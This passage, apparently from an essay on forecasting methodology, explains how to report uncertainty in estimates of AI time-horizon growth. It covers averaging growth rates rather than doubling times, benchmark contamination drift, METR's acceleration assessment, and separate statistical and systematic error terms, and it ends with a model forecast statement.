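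Averages should use growth rates rather than doubling times. If a time horizon doubles every 3 months for one year and every 12 months for the next, it doubles five times in two years, or once every 4.8 months. Averaging the two doubling times gives 7.5 months, which would mean only 3.2 doublings.

The same mistake can occur in a Bayesian analysis, when a program converts each posterior draw to a doubling time and takes the mean. For growth of 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.36, the error is small. With a standard deviation of 1.38, about 3% of the draws have negative growth, and about one in 200 has a doubling time of more than ten years. A few draws near zero can then dominate the mean, so it changes from run to run. The median growth rate is stable, and dividing 12 by it gives a sensible central doubling time in months.

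### From a growth rate to a date

Forecasters usually want to know when models will reach some level. If that level is $k$ doublings away and growth stays at $g$ doublings a year, the wait is $k/g$ years. The constructed example gives these results for five more doublings, a 32-fold increase in the time horizon:

| Growth rate used | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.7 years | 1.5 to 1.9 years |
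| Bayesian model | 1.9 years | 1.5 to 2.6 years |

The earliest plausible date is almost the same in both rows, but allowing for contamination makes the latest one more than eight months later. The correction lowers the growth rate and the extra uncertainty widens the interval, so the two effects nearly cancel at the fast end. An analyst who thinks contamination is possible therefore has little reason to push back the earliest plausible date.

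The calculation assumes that the starting point is right. Constant inflation doesn't change a growth rate, but it does shift a projected date, because it overstates the starting point. A larger drift delays the date both by slowing true growth and by lowering the true starting point. Suppose the target is a fixed horizon, 32 times as long as the newest model's measured one, and inflation was zero at the start of the two-year series. With a drift of 0.4 doublings a year, the newest model's horizon is overstated by 0.8 doublings, so the target is 5.8 doublings away instead of 5. At 2.6 doublings a year, reaching it takes 2.2 years, compared with 1.9 if only the growth rate is corrected. With a drift of 1.0, it takes 3.5 years instead of 2.5.

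A forecast of a future test result, such as the next measured horizon, should instead use the uncorrected rate if contamination is likely to keep rising as before, because the new measurement will be inflated too. Forecasters have to say whether they are predicting measured or true capability.

Other uncertainties can be larger than contamination. METR's January note mentions a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. In that model, changing one parameter, which controls how growth in time horizons speeds up or slows down, can move the arrival of an AI system that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. No interval around a constant growth rate covers that possibility, so forecasters should state that they assume the trend continues.

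Ranges also widen when a forecaster uses a growth estimate in further calculations. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses an estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed to work out how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra first estimates that algorithms are improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Squaring increases the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom from 1.5 to 2.25. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra settles on roughly 10, but describes this as very uncertain.

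A forecast given as percentiles is easy to check in principle, but forecasters should also consider whether the test will be precise enough to check it. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already contains the whole range from 15 to 40 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring nearly all of that range.

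### What forecasters publish now

METR's January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and adds that "we mean those error bars". Its writer has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The note also advises against caring whether a new model is 10 or 20% above the previous best. By this standard, the important result is the slope of the long-run trend rather than the horizon of any one model.

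A harder case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa separates three ranges around that figure. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index, growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Finally, the team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and they based this judgement partly on evidence Anthropic had redacted.

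METR published a sampling interval, a range across analyses and an overall judgement, which is more than most forecasters do. A range for drift would also have been useful. If the earlier rate was about 14 index points a year, like that of the leading models on Epoch AI's index, drift would have had to rise by about 7 points a year to bring the lower end of the confidence interval down to no acceleration. Under the analysis that gave 1.1, a rise of 1.4 points a year would be enough to bring the estimate itself down to no acceleration.

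When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from the assessment. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Such tuning inflates scores much as contamination does, so the drop may partly come from the kind of error that a range for drift is meant to cover.

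Much of this detail disappeared as others repeated the result. The summary line of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story on Scripps News, gives "around twice as quickly" without a range. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, keeps the range of 1.3 to 3 but calls it a confidence interval, although the team set it by judgement rather than by formula. Lorica's two-minute article, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), keeps more of the detail, including both the range of 1.1 to 2.9 and the lower figure of 1.4.

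In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and its guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. From these they derive a single figure, a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same number, since $2^{0.8} = 1.74$. Even if the 80% is exactly right, the same calculation applied to METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4.

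They then keep only the runs of their forecasting model that match the estimate. With an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" is February 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. When they also require an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later. Simpler extrapolations in the same post give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

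Publishing several methods side by side is good practice because it lets readers see how much the date depends on the method. But conditioning on 1.7 alone, like a plug-in correction, treats an uncertain estimate as exact. The alternative is to weight each run by how plausible its acceleration is, with most of the weight between 1.2 and 2.4. The weighting matters here because a value of 1.7 or more had a probability below 4% under the most aggressive of the group's earlier forecasts, and when an observation is that unlikely under a model, its exact size strongly affects which runs survive.

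Epoch AI fitted different curves to four measures of capability, compared how well each predicted data held back from the fitting, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. Holding back data protects against fitting noise but not against drift, because the held-back scores are inflated too, and a curve that fits the inflation will predict them better.

Reanalysts can also name the errors they couldn't measure. ErnestScribbler does this in the opening summary of the check on METR's human task times, so a reader who stops after two paragraphs still learns about the main gap.

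### Separate error terms in physics

Particle physicists routinely list statistical and systematic errors separately. In 2015 the ATLAS and CMS experiments at CERN gave the mass of the Higgs boson as 125.09 ± 0.21 (statistical) ± 0.11 (systematic) GeV, an energy unit also used for mass. The total error, the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, is 0.24 GeV. The statistical error was larger, so readers could see that more collisions would improve the result considerably.

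In the same notation, the constructed example's growth rate is

$$2.6 \pm 0.20\ (\text{sampling}) \pm 0.30\ (\text{drift})\ \text{doublings a year}$$

where each error is one standard deviation. Here the drift term is the larger one. The notation also helps anyone who combines several trends. Sampling errors from separate sets of tasks are mostly independent and partly cancel in an average. Errors from the same assumed drift don't cancel, and an analyst who receives only the total of 0.36 can't treat the two differently.

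The convention protects only against errors that someone has thought of. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, which was six times the combined error of 6.9 (statistical) and 7.4 (systematic). The physicists later found that a loose fibre-optic cable, which their list of systematic errors didn't cover, had shifted the timing by more than 70 nanoseconds. An assumed range for drift can be wrong in the same way, so it helps to publish the breakdown value too, which doesn't depend on that range.

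### How readers respond to uncertainty

Forecasters sometimes leave out ranges because they fear losing their readers' trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts on subjects such as unemployment and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw the statement regarded the numbers as less certain, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements that a figure could be somewhat higher or lower caused most of the fall, while numerical ranges reduced trust less.

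Other experiments suggest that the kind of uncertainty matters. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Howe and colleagues showed Americans forecasts of sea-level rise. Adding a best and a worst case increased trust in the scientists, but not when the text also said that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

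Schneider and colleagues found that people trusted information less, and relied on it less in decisions, when told that the evidence behind it was weak or of uncertain quality (*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making in a public health context*, 2022). Telling people that the evidence was strong made little difference compared with saying nothing about its quality.

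A forecaster who admits that the range for drift is mostly judgement should therefore expect to lose some trust, which is appropriate if the evidence is weak. The experiments also support writing "drift between −0.2 and 1.0 doublings a year" rather than "contamination may have affected these results", because the second gives readers no way to limit their doubt. But the participants saw only a single range or a short statement, so the results don't show how people handle two intervals and a breakdown value.

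The main objection to the checklist is that several ranges may confuse readers, and motivated readers can pick whichever one suits them. They can quote the uncorrected doubling time of 3.5 to 4.6 months to alarm people, or the 6.3 months at the slow end of the corrected interval to reassure them. What happened to METR's assessment shows that this worry is realistic. Even experts struggle to interpret a single interval. Hoekstra and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave 120 researchers six false statements about a confidence interval, and on average the researchers accepted more than three.

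The forecaster should make the interval that includes contamination uncertainty the headline, so that a reader who remembers only one range remembers the one with the fewest known omissions. The forecaster should also publish the other intervals and label each by what it leaves out, because publishing a single interval hides the selection from readers. Choosing the method before seeing the results, as Zhu did for the index of AI prices, is also necessary because readers could otherwise suspect the choice of headline.

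An interval that includes contamination uncertainty can also be abused. A forecaster who fears being wrong can assume such a wide range for drift that no result could contradict the interval, and a critic can do the same to dismiss a well-measured trend. Readers can detect this if the source of the assumed range is published. Reporting the sampling interval alongside shows them how much width the assumption added.

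### A model statement

Filled in from the constructed example, with the Bayesian interval as the headline, the whole checklist fits into five sentences:

> After correcting for contamination, we estimate that the 50% time horizon of leading AI models on these tasks has doubled about every 4.6 months over the past two years (95% credible interval 3.6 to 6.3 months), or 2.6 times a year (1.9 to 3.3). Without the correction, the doubling time is 4.0 months, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 4.6 months that covers only sampling error. We assume that rising contamination added 0.4 doublings a year to measured growth (95% range −0.2 to 1.0), which is our judgement and not an estimate from these data. If contamination added more than 0.89 doublings a year, we could no longer be confident that horizons double in under 7 months, and if it added more than 1.29, our best estimate of the doubling time would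 be longer than 7 months. If corrected growth continues at the same rate, five more doublings will take 1.5 to 2.6 years.
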